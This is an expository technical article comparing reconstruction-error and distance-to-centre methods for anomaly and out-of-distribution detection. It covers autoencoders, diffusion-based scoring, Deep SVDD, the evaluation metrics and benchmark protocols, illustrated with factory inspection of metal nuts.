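# Learned distance scores and reconstruction error in anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

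## Anomaly scores, thresholds and how detectors are tested

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not come from the same distribution as the data a detector should accept. Those data are called normal or in-distribution data, where "normal" does not refer to the bell curve. Banks use anomaly detection to find fraudulent payments, network operators to find intrusions, and factories to find damaged parts. Two popular methods use neural networks. One measures the error a network makes when it tries to reproduce an input, and the other measures the distance between the input and normal examples. Researchers disagree about which works better, partly because they disagree about how to measure success.

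*The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021) presents a public collection of images for tasks such as inspecting metal nuts on a production line. It covers fifteen types of object and surface. For metal nuts, it has 220 training images, all of sound nuts, and a test set of 22 sound nuts and 93 defective ones. The training set matches conditions in a factory, where sound nuts are plentiful, defective ones are scarce, and nobody can list in advance every way a nut can go wrong. An ordinary classifier trained on both kinds would learn only the types of damage in its training images. The detector instead has to learn what a sound nut looks like and treat departures from that as suspect.

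### Scores, thresholds and representations

A detector assigns each input a number called an anomaly score, and a higher score marks the input as more anomalous. Sorting a day's nuts by score gives a ranking, and the camera rejects every nut that scores at or above a threshold. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) defines a perfect ranking as one in which every anomaly scores higher than every normal input, so some threshold separates the two without mistakes. With any other ranking, the factory has to trade false alarms against missed defects.

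The size of a raw score means little by itself. Squaring a set of positive scores changes their values but not their order, so the factory can't interpret a score of 0.8 until it knows what defect-free nuts usually score. One simple way to set a threshold is to score some defect-free nuts kept out of training and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. Conformal p-values build on the same idea by expressing a score as its rank among such held-out scores.

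*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the inputs x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small threshold. Most anomaly scores are attempts to approximate this ideal. The definition is useful only if normal data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which is called the concentration assumption. Even a perfect model of normal data raises some false alarms, because some normal inputs are rare. In the paper's example, where cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly and a LaPerm is only a rare breed of cat, but both have low density, so a density-based score flags both. It would also flag a harmless nut with an unusual sheen.

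Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to find low density, because a white cat can be closer in raw pixels to a white dog than to a black cat. Detectors therefore often work with a representation, the vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an input. In a good representation, inputs that are similar in relevant ways are close together.

An autoencoder is a network trained on normal data to encode an input, usually into fewer numbers, and decode it back. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the input and the output.

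A distance score measures how far an input's representation is from normal data, for instance from a fixed centre or from the nearest stored normal examples. Some detectors use a network trained so that this distance separates normal inputs from anomalies, while others reuse a network trained for another purpose.

Bouman and Heskes criticise reconstruction error as a proxy for how anomalous an input is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing undamaged nuts accurately, but does not penalise it for reconstructing a scratched nut just as accurately, in which case the scratched nut gets a low score and passes. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point geometrically, arguing that the objective constrains what the network does with normal samples but does not limit what else it can reproduce. The detector therefore relies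 on the extra assumption that anomalies are harder to reconstruct. That may well hold for a given product and kind of damage, but it needs checking. Distance to a centre needs its own assumption, because pulling undamaged nuts together in a representation does not by itself push scratched ones away.

### What the detector gets to train on

If the factory records a week of production and nobody sorts the pictures, the detector trains on unlabelled data that may contain anomalies. Ruff and colleagues model such data as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal inputs, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the contamination, the share of unrecognised anomalies in the data. As η grows, the detector's model of normal inputs expands to include the defects. In one common version of this setting, there is no separate test set, and the detector ranks the same inputs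 it was trained on.

If an inspector first removes every defective nut, the detector trains only on normal data. Bergmann and colleagues set up their dataset this way. Ruff and colleagues doubt that practitioners are often completely certain their data are all normal, and they treat this setting as the unlabelled one with less concern about contamination.

If the factory has also kept some rejected nuts, a detector can train on normal data plus these few labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues report that known anomalies can improve detection considerably, but future defects may look different from the ones the factory kept. A related method, outlier exposure, uses large collections of unrelated data, such as stock photographs, as substitute anomalies.

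Papers use the term "semi-supervised" for different training settings. Bouman and Heskes use it for training on normal data only. Ruff and colleagues call that usage confusing and reserve the term for training that includes labelled examples alongside unlabelled ones. Two "semi-supervised" results may therefore come from detectors that were trained with quite different information.

### Out-of-distribution detection

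Without a detector, a food classifier given a selfie will label it as some dish. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs before the classifier answers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, place it and anomaly detection in one framework, since both define a distribution to accept and try to reject the rest. Anomaly detection treats normal data as a single whole, whereas an out-of-distribution detector usually screens inputs for a model that distinguishes several known classes, and it must not reduce the model's accuracy on them. The training data differ accordingly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that anomaly detection typically has only normal samples, while out-of-distribution detection has labelled categories.

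Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the appearance of inputs changes but their class does not, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this distinction to separate the two fields, assigning subtle deviations such as industrial defects to anomaly detection and unknown classes to out-of-distribution detection. Yang and colleagues define anomaly detection more broadly, including the case where a single class is normal and objects of other classes are the anomalies. The boundary between the fields is a convention, and many of the same scores work in both.

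A more substantial disagreement is about which changes should raise an alarm. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that an object recogniser should tolerate differences in camera or image compression and flag only a change in what the object is. That rule would fail for the nut camera, which must flag a scratched nut even though it is still a nut. Yet the camera must also ignore some changes, such as a dimmed lamp. MVTec AD 2, a newer inspection dataset from the company that made the nut images, tests for this by including lighting conditions at test time that the training images may not contain. Images of sound nuts alone cannot settle which differences count, so someone who knows the job has to decide.

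### Measuring a ranking

AUC-ROC is one of the three most used measures for testing detectors. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly rejected, over every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

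AUC-PR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies, and recall the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. Researchers usually estimate the area by average precision, for which Ahmed and Courville give the formula

average precision = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁),

where k runs through the thresholds from strictest to loosest. Guessing earns a value equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, which changes from one test set to the next.

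FPR95 is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal data, so a lower value is better.

AUC-ROC, average precision and FPR95 can disagree sharply about the same ranking. For example, the camera might score 1,000 nuts, 10 of them defective, and rank 10 sound nuts with odd reflections highest, followed by the 10 defective nuts and then the other 980 sound ones. Each defective nut outranks 980 of the 990 sound nuts, so AUC-ROC is 980/990, or about 0.99. Precision is 1/11 at the first defective nut, 2/12 at the second, and so on to 10/20 at the last. Recall rises by a tenth at each one, so average precision is the mean of those ten fractions, about 0.33. FPR95 is 0, a perfect result, because the threshold that accepts 95% of sound nuts is below the scores of all 10 defective nuts.

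| Nuts rejected | Defects caught | Sound nuts rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 59 (the FPR95 threshold) | 10 | 49 | 17% |

With this detector, an inspector who has time to examine ten nuts a day would find no defects, while one with time for twenty would find them all. The two areas differ because defects are rare. If the test set held 990 defective nuts instead of 10, all still ranked just below the ten shiny ones, AUC-ROC would stay at 0.99 and average precision would rise to about 0.95. Ahmed and Courville leave AUC-ROC out of their evaluation for this reason, and Ruff and colleagues recommend reporting both areas when nobody has settled how serious one type of error is relative to the other. When only k alarms can be investigated each day, as on a bank's fraud desk, they prefer precision among the top k.

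Readers also need to know which class a paper treats as positive. In FPR95 the positives are normal inputs, so a false positive is an anomaly accepted as normal. Elsewhere the positives are anomalies, so a false positive is a normal input flagged as an anomaly. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) documents papers that make opposite choices, and others that split the same data differently into training and test sets. Swapping the classes does not change AUC-ROC but does change precision, recall and AUC-PR, so those three metrics are not comparable between papers that choose different positive classes.

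### The one-class protocol

Real anomalies are hard to collect, so researchers create them from datasets that already have class labels. They train the detector on one class, which counts as normal, and treat every other class as anomalous at test time. With MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the detector might train on zeros and then have to reject the digits 1 to 9. Researchers repeat this for each class and average the AUC-ROC. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) applies the protocol to MNIST, to the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10 and to 30 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. According to *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (2021), virtually all papers on deep anomaly detection at leading venues had used this protocol. That paper adds a harder variant in which several classes together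 count as normal.

Treating one class of a labelled dataset as normal and the rest as anomalies provides plentiful test data with undisputed labels. Bergmann and colleagues object that these anomalies differ greatly from the training data, which leaves it unclear how a method would handle small deviations. Telling aeroplanes from frogs, for example, is little evidence that a detector can find scratches. Ahmed and Courville add that practical one-class problems usually involve subtle variations of the same object, and they recommend holding out one class at a time and training on all the others. The share of anomalies is also too high. With ten classes of equal size, nine tenths of the test inputs are anomalies, so a detector that guesses gets an average precision of 0.9.

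Scores on the protocol also depend heavily on what data the detector may learn from. Yamaç and colleagues trained autoencoders from scratch and reached an average AUC-ROC of 71.7% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports performance of around 99% on the CIFAR datasets for work that starts from a model pretrained on images and text. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) found that the top nine methods on one-class CIFAR-10 all relied on outlier exposure or pretrained networks rather than learning from one class alone. Even Yamaç and colleagues, who trained on normal data only, chose which version of each network to keep by using a validation set that contained anomalies,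 which a factory with no defective nuts could not do.

Changing the anomalies can reverse the ranking of detectors. Ruff and colleagues compared nine methods on MNIST digits with artificial corruptions and on the industrial images of Bergmann and colleagues. On digits corrupted with fog, an autoencoder scored an AUC-ROC of 100%, while a deep one-class network, which learns a boundary around normal data, scored 17.4%, far worse than guessing. On the images of metal nuts, the autoencoder scored 45.5% and the one-class network 85.2%.

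Averaging over many datasets does not solve the problem. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, invented a deliberately crude score, the fraction of an input's features that fall below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. On ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets, it ranked second of five methods, slightly ahead of two neural network detectors, and none of its differences from the other methods was statistically significant. But the score misses an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's feature values is ordinary.

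## The case for reconstruction error

An autoencoder can detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal data, the anomaly that the crude quantile score misses. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and the autoencoder encodes each point as a single number, its angle. The decoder turns any angle back into a point on the ring, so whatever code the encoder gives the middle point, the output lies exactly 1 away from the input. The autoencoder reconstructs points on the ring almost exactly.

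### From input to score

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder φₑ takes an input x of D numbers and outputs a code z = φₑ(x) of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than D. For a colour photograph of a nut measuring 256 by 256 pixels, D is 196,608, and d might be a few hundred. The decoder φ_d sees only the code and outputs an image of the original size. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to minimise

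(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − φ_d(φₑ(xᵢ))‖² + R

over n normal images, where R stands for any extra penalty, such as one on large weights. The anomaly score of a new image is its own squared error, ‖x − φ_d(φₑ(x))‖².

The narrow code is called the bottleneck. Without it or some other restriction, the network could reach zero loss by copying every input and learn nothing about nuts. A few hundred numbers cannot store every pixel, so the network has to use regularities in the pictures. This assumes that normal data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, which Ruff and colleagues call the manifold assumption. Pictures of sound nuts differ mainly in position, rotation, lighting and sheen, so a code that records those few quantities is enough to reconstruct the picture.

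The narrow code is also why defenders of reconstruction error expect anomalies to be harder to reconstruct. Because the code did not need to represent scratches in training, the decoder should reproduce a scratched metal surface without the scratch, which would then appear in the difference between input and output. Bouman and Heskes show that this sometimes fails.

### Reconstruction error as a distance

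The simplest case is principal component analysis, a classical method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. It finds the flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) closest to the data and reconstructs each input as the nearest point in it, so the squared reconstruction error is exactly the squared distance to the subspace. Ruff and colleagues note that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder recovers the same subspace. A nonlinear autoencoder can fit a curved surface instead.

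If a network maps each input to the nearest point of its output set (all the outputs it can produce), its reconstruction error is also the distance from the input to that set. Yamaç and colleagues stress that error and distance are equal only under that condition. Otherwise the error can exceed the distance but never fall below it, because no output is closer than the nearest one. A small error therefore proves that an input is close to the output set, but a large error may only mean that the network maps the input to an output that isn't the nearest. When the condition holds, reconstruction error and centre distance are both distances, but reconstruction error is measured in input space to a surface fitted to the data, while centre distance is measured in a representation to a single point.

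Whether the distance is useful depends on the shape of the output set. For example, a machine with three valves might normally have exactly one of the first two open and the third shut. Its normal readings would then lie on two perpendicular lines through the origin. The table compares three possible output sets.

| Valve readings | Distance to the two lines | Distance to the plane containing them | Distance to the point where they cross |
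|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), normal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 3, 0), both valves open | 3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| (0, 0, 2), third valve open | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the output set is the whole plane, the score misses the machine with both valves open. If the set is only the crossing point, a normal machine scores higher than a machine with its third valve open. Among all sets that contain the normal data, the two lines give every anomaly the largest distance, because adding points to a set can't increase its distance from an input. A linear network can't produce this set. If it reproduces (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), it must also reproduce their sum, (3, 3, 0), so Yamaç and colleagues conclude that a tight fit generally needs a nonlinear network.

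In *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, Bauer (2026) uses this geometry to argue against the main alternative, drawing a boundary around normal data. If images of sound nuts lie near a thin surface, any boundary that encloses the surface also encloses empty space around it. Bauer illustrates this with the one-class support vector machine, a classical method that builds its boundary from similarity to training examples. If similarity extends far from each example, the boundary admits defects close to the surface. If it extends only a short way, the boundary rejects sound nuts that fall in the gaps between examples. A projection onto the surface avoids this trade-off because it leaves normal inputs unchanged and moves all others, so the test is whether the input changes.

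Bauer also claims that reconstruction error has an advantage over density-based scores, which flag rare but normal inputs such as the LaPerm cat or the undamaged nut with an unusual sheen. With an ideal projection, a rare input that lies on the surface has zero error. But rare variants have little influence on a real autoencoder's training, and Yamaç and colleagues predict that a network with too little capacity will keep what all groups of normal data share and discard what is specific to one. Bauer's benchmark scores do not isolate the effect, so the claim rests on the geometric argument.

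### Practical advantages

A factory can train an autoencoder using only photographs of sound nuts. Training it to reconstruct those photographs also rules out an easy failure. A network trained only to bring normal inputs close to a centre can reach a perfect loss by mapping every input to that centre, which makes all distances zero. If an autoencoder gives the same output for every image, the lowest loss it can reach is the full variance of the training set, which it gets by always producing the average image. Any code that captures one real difference between nuts gives a lower loss. Ruff and colleagues caution that training can still end in poor solutions, particularly when the network's layers include bias terms, the constants added to each layer's output.

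The reconstruction has the same shape as the input, so the detector can compare the two pixel by pixel and show an inspector where a defect lies. Bauer's procedure smooths the error map, applies a threshold to outline the damaged region, and sums the map to score the whole image. Taking the maximum instead of the sum makes the score depend less on the defect's size.

The normal image nearest to the input may differ from it slightly everywhere, which would spread error over undamaged metal in the error map. Bauer therefore defines a "conservative projection", which picks the normal image that changes the fewest pixels. Bauer acknowledges that the map can still miss logical anomalies. An extra but flawless nut in a package, for example, may look normal in every part and leave no error at all.

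Reconstruction error also ranks normal inputs among themselves, so a factory can see which defect-free nuts are most typical. According to Ruff and colleagues, standard one-class methods usually do not rank normal inputs, because their loss treats every point inside the boundary the same.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

For images, the case for reconstruction error rests on newer designs, because the plain pixel autoencoder is weak on inspection photographs. In Bauer's comparison, it reached an average image-level AUC-ROC of 63.0% on MVTec AD. Deep SVDD, which scores an image by its distance to a centre in feature space, reached 77.9% using a pretrained network. Bauer's own autoencoder, trained to restore images with foreign textures blended into them, reached 99.9%.

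Most of those designs have the network reconstruct features, the numbers that a pretrained image network computes at each position in a picture. Luo, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that this is because features carry more information about content than raw pixels do, and normal and abnormal regions differ more clearly in them. Shallow layers preserve fine detail that helps detect small defects, and deeper layers capture larger structures.

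*Dinomaly* (2024) is a widely followed reconstruction-based design, which Guo, Lu and colleagues extended in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025).

1. A pretrained transformer with twelve layers processes the image, and the detector collects the features from layers 3 to 10.
2. The detector adds these eight sets of features together and passes the sum through a small bottleneck network. During training, the bottleneck switches off random units, which makes it harder for the decoder to copy its input.
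3. A decoder of eight layers tries to reproduce the features that the detector collected.
4. Training on normal images minimises the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the original and reconstructed feature vectors. At test time, poorly reproduced positions mark the defect.

Guo and colleagues also subtract a summary vector for the whole image from the features, because the same patch can be normal on one product and a defect on another.

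The test design matters as much as the architecture. Older detectors trained a separate model for each product. Guo and colleagues train one model on all products in a dataset, which is harder because more varied normal data require a wider output set. Luo and colleagues observed that models copy anomalies more as normal data grow more varied. The single Dinomaly2 model nonetheless matched or beat the specialised models. With only eight normal images per product, it reached 98.7% on MVTec AD and 97.4% on VisA, a set of twelve kinds of object. Guo and colleagues also mixed the products and applied one threshold to all of them, which exposes detectors that depend on separate calibration for each product.

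The table gives image-level AUC-ROC. The first four rows come from Bauer, who took the scores of recent competing methods from earlier publications, so test conditions vary somewhat.

| Detector | What the score compares | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Pixels with their reconstruction | 63.0% | 54.9% |
| Deep SVDD | Representation with a centre | 77.9% | 62.2% |
| PatchCore | Features with the nearest stored normal features | 99.2% | 94.7% |
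| Bauer's autoencoder | Pixels with their reconstruction | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Dinomaly2 | Features with their reconstruction | 99.9% | 99.3% |

PatchCore scores near the top on MVTec AD without reconstructing anything, so pretrained features probably account for much of Dinomaly2's success. But Bauer's detector reaches similar scores from pixels, which suggests that a well-constrained reconstruction can also work without pretrained features.

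Good detectors are hard to tell apart on MVTec AD. Real-IAD is harder, with thirty kinds of object photographed from several angles and a test set of more than 114,000 images, and Dinomaly2 scored 92.1% on it. The original *Dinomaly* results on Real-IAD also show how much the choice of metric matters for locating defects. For audio jacks, *Dinomaly* had a pixel-level AUC-ROC of 98.7%, barely ahead of the 97.6% of UniAD, an earlier feature-reconstruction method, but its average precision was 48.1% against UniAD's 20.0%. Little of this difference shows up in AUC-ROC because defective pixels are rare. On button batteries, DeSTSeg, which trains on artificial defects, located them with an average precision of 63.9% against *Dinomaly*'s 46.9%, although *Dinomaly* had the higher AUC-ROC.

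Later work tries to make the set of possible outputs neither too narrow nor too wide. *Pro-AD* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds each reconstruction from learned prototypes, which are vectors that summarise normal features. With only a few prototypes, a detector fails to reconstruct complicated normal parts, and with many it can reconstruct anomalies too. *Pro-AD* uses as many prototypes as there are patches in the image and constrains how the decoder combines them. It reached 99.8% on MVTec AD with one model for all products.

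Ninh, Thai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SwinAD* that the transformers in designs like *Dinomaly* favour the overall meaning of an image at the expense of fine detail. Their method reconstructs features from a frozen Swin Transformer V2, whose four stages run from local texture to whole structures. It reconstructs the features twice at each scale so that one output does not have to represent every normal variant, and the reconstruction differences across scales form the error map. On MVTec AD, VisA and Real-IAD, its image-level results were competitive with earlier methods. Its clearest gain was in locating defects on MVTec AD, measured by pixel-level average precision.

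### Scoring by denoising error

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, provide the other main modern form of reconstruction. Training adds random noise to a normal input and teaches a network to remove it. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) write the noisy version of an input x as αx + βε, where ε is Gaussian noise and the weights α and β set the noise level. The score is the squared difference between x and the network's estimate of it, averaged over noise levels and random draws. The noise serves as the bottleneck by destroying detail, which the network has to fill in from what it learned about normal data.

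A one-dimensional case shows why reconstruction error behaves like a distance. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and we add noise of variance 1. The best denoiser halves the noisy value, and the expected squared error for a reading x is (x² + 1)/4. A normal reading scores 0.5 on average, and a reading of 4 scores 4.25.

In the same example, the score fails on a broken sensor stuck at 0, which scores 0.25, less than the average normal reading. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The average score of anomalies minus that of normal inputs equals the difference in how hard the two are to denoise, plus a nonnegative term for the mismatch between their distributions. For the stuck sensor, these terms are −0.5 and +0.25, so its score is 0.25 below the normal average. To compensate, *DUO* adds a second signal, the sensitivity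 of the network's internal features to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues tested it on twelve pairs of image datasets, treating one dataset in each pair as normal, and its average AUC-ROC was about six points higher than that of the strongest earlier methods.

Detectors differ in how much denoising they do. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026), which looks for abnormal cells, adds noise to an image x up to a chosen step and then removes it one step at a time. This produces a "pseudo-normal" image x̂ and an error map |x − x̂|, and the score is the mean of the squared differences. *Correcting Deviations from Normality* points out that diffusion models have trouble changing only the anomalous region and may degrade normal parts, which creates reconstruction error where there is no anomaly. Part of an anomaly can also survive into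 the output, and *SurvAD* (2026) measures that share.

Other detectors skip the step-by-step reconstruction. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026), a method for screening computer chips, adds noise at several intermediate levels, has the network predict the noise each time, and averages the prediction errors. This takes one network pass per level, which suits a production line testing many chips.

Single-step scoring also works outside inspection. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply it to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and tends to overestimate the value of actions not in the record. Their detector adds noise to a proposed action, denoises it once, and flags the action if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on recorded actions. They argue that this method suits data with several distinct clusters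 of good actions, which simpler models tend to average into an action nobody took.

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to categorical data. In *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026) instead hide some entries of a record and have a network trained on normal records predict them from the rest. The score is the average of −log p over the hidden entries, where p is the probability the network gave to the true value. For example, the network might give a payment's currency a probability of 0.9 if it fits the country, so −log p is about 0.1, while a currency with a probability of 0.01 has a −log p of about 4.6. They tested the method on fourteen tabular and four text datasets, and on the tabular data it had the best average rank against twelve other detectors.

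## The case for training on distance to a centre

Every reconstruction detector limits how much of its input the network can copy, whether through a narrow code, added noise or hidden entries, and someone has to choose how strict that limit is. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, based their case against autoencoders on the difficulty of this choice. In a factory that inspects nuts, an autoencoder with too loose a limit copies scratched nuts as well as sound ones, while one with too strict a limit outputs the average image for every input. A useful limit lies somewhere in between, but the factory has no defective nuts for testing code sizes, and nobody knows in advance in how many independent ways pictures of sound nuts vary.

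They also objected to the training goal, because an autoencoder is trained to compress its inputs and its error is only afterwards used as an anomaly score. In 2018 nearly every deep anomaly detector relied on a network trained for another purpose. Some passed the autoencoder's code to a classical detector, and others scored inputs directly by reconstruction error. AnoGAN, then a recent method, trained a generator to produce images like the normal ones, searched for the generated image closest to each test image, and used the remaining difference as the score. Its users still had to decide how restricted the generator should be.

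Ruff and colleagues proposed training a network to map normal data into as small a region as possible and using the distance from that region's centre as the anomaly score. Training minimises the spread of the normal data directly, so nobody has to set the spread beforehand. They named the method Deep SVDD, after support vector data description, a classical detector.

### The smallest sphere around the data

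Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. The sphere has to be small because a huge one would accept every nut, sound or defective. If anomalies were equally likely to occur anywhere, the share of them inside the sphere would be proportional to its volume, so minimising the volume substitutes for training on defective examples, which the factory lacks.

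For n training inputs, a centre c and a radius R, SVDD minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φₖ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ measures how far input i lies outside the sphere, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for lying outside it. A small ν penalizes each violation heavily, so the sphere grows until it holds nearly all the inputs. The function φₖ maps inputs into the feature space where the method draws the sphere.

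The feature space matters because a sphere around raw inputs often has the wrong shape. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are −1 and 1. The smallest sphere around them has its centre at 0, so a reading of 0, which never occurs in normal operation, gets the lowest possible score. SVDD can avoid this with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of their feature vectors. The algorithm never has to compute the vectors themselves. Expanding the squared distance from a new input z to the centre gives a score that uses only kernel values:

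k(z, z) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Solving the minimisation gives the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1. Only training inputs on or outside the boundary, called support vectors, have nonzero weights. For the sensor, both weights are ½. The table compares a sphere around the raw readings with two Gaussian kernels, a narrow one, exp(−(x − y)²), and a wide one, exp(−(x − y)²/10).

| Reading | Score, raw sphere | Score, narrow kernel | Score, wide kernel |
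|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1, normal | 1 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0, between the normal readings | 0 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 3, far from both | 9 | 1.49 | 0.96 |

The narrow kernel ranks both anomalies above the normal readings, while the wide one produces the same error as the raw sphere. Having to choose the width is kernel SVDD's version of the autoencoder's compression problem. Ruff and colleagues chose it by trying ten widths on a labelled tenth of the test data, which they acknowledged gave kernel SVDD a small advantage.

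The one-class support vector machine, which separates the feature vectors from the origin with a plane, produces the same detector as SVDD when both use a Gaussian kernel. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) describes the method's goal as finding a simple region such that a new point from the training distribution falls outside it with probability at most ν.

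Kernel methods scale badly. They need the similarity of every pair of training inputs, which for 5,000 images is a matrix of 25 million entries, and they must keep the support vectors in memory to score new inputs. On images, they also need someone to design good features first.

### Replacing the kernel with a network

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel's fixed feature map with a neural network φ(x; W), whose weights W it learns together with the sphere. The soft-boundary version minimises

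R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max{0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖².

The first two terms are the SVDD objective, with the constraint written as a penalty. The last term discourages large weights in each layer l, with λ set to 10⁻⁶ in the experiments. Ruff and colleagues argue that to map all the sound nuts close to one point, the network must extract what their pictures have in common. A scratched nut departs from this common pattern, so it should land farther away, but the objective does not enforce this. Deep SAD, a later version, adds labelled anomalies to enforce it.

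When most of the training data are normal, Ruff and colleagues recommend a simpler objective, which they call One-Class Deep SVDD:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖².

This is the soft-boundary objective with ν set to 1, where the radius cancels out. Like the autoencoder's loss, it averages the squared distance between a network's output and a target. The autoencoder's target is a different picture each time, but Deep SVDD uses the same short vector for every picture, so its loss doesn't reward preserving details that vary from one sound nut to the next.

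The soft-boundary version learns only from images outside the sphere, because an image inside has no penalty and does not affect the weights. Each image outside counts 1/ν times as much as it would in the One-Class version, or a hundred times as much when ν is 0.01. If the training data include an unnoticed defective nut, the radius can leave it outside the sphere, but training also pulls it towards the sphere.

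Both versions score a new input by its squared distance to the centre,

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖²,

where W* are the trained weights. In the soft-boundary version, users can subtract R², so that inputs outside the sphere have positive scores. Subtracting a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. The One-Class version has no radius and therefore no built-in threshold. In exchange, as *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) points out, it has no settings that depend on the data, such as ν. Scoring takes one pass through the network and requires no stored training examples.

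The full procedure in the 2018 experiments had four steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on the normal class, using an encoder with the same layers as the final detector.
2. Discard the decoder, pass normal training images through the encoder, and take the mean of the outputs as the centre c, which then stays fixed.
3. Continue training the encoder on the Deep SVDD objective.
4. In the soft-boundary version, stop after every fifth pass through the data, hold the weights still and solve for the best radius.

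Step 4 alternates between weights and radius because they usually have different scales, which makes a single learning rate inefficient. Alternating also keeps training going. Once the network has pulled every outlying picture into the sphere, the penalty is zero, and only the small weight term changes the weights until the next radius update shrinks the sphere. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes the solution for the radius as the (1 − ν) quantile of the distances to the centre, recomputed at every iteration.

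If training could move the centre c, the network could easily learn to map every input to the same point. Ruff and colleagues prevent this collapse by fixing c and restricting the network's architecture, for instance by removing bias terms. Other positions for c gave them similar results, but training converged faster and more reliably when c was near the network's initial outputs. DeepOD, a library of deep anomaly detectors, also moves any coordinate of c that is within 0.1 of zero to 0.1 or −0.1, because a network without bias terms can output zero for every input by setting its weights to zero.

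### What ν guarantees

Suppose the factory trains the soft-boundary version on its 220 pictures of sound nuts with ν = 0.01, so that νn is 2.2. If the weights stay fixed and the sphere shrinks so that R² falls by a small amount δ, the penalty rises by δ/2.2, or about 0.45δ, for each picture outside the sphere. With two pictures outside, the penalty rises by 0.91δ, which is less than the fall in R², so shrinking lowers the loss. With three outside, the penalty would rise by 1.36δ and the loss would increase. The best sphere for these weights therefore has two pictures outside and a third exactly on its surface.

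The share of pictures outside, 0.9%, is therefore at most ν, and the share on the surface or outside, 1.4%, is at least ν. Ruff and colleagues prove that this holds in general and call it the ν-property, after the same property in kernel methods. If the factory believes that about 1% of the training pictures show unnoticed defects, it can set ν to 0.01 to leave about that many outside.

The guarantee covers only the number of training pictures outside the sphere. Those pictures may not be the defective ones, and the guarantee does not cover how many future defects the detector will catch or how often it will raise false alarms on new pictures. The network was trained to pull these particular 220 pictures inwards, so new pictures of sound nuts may fall outside more than 1% of the time.

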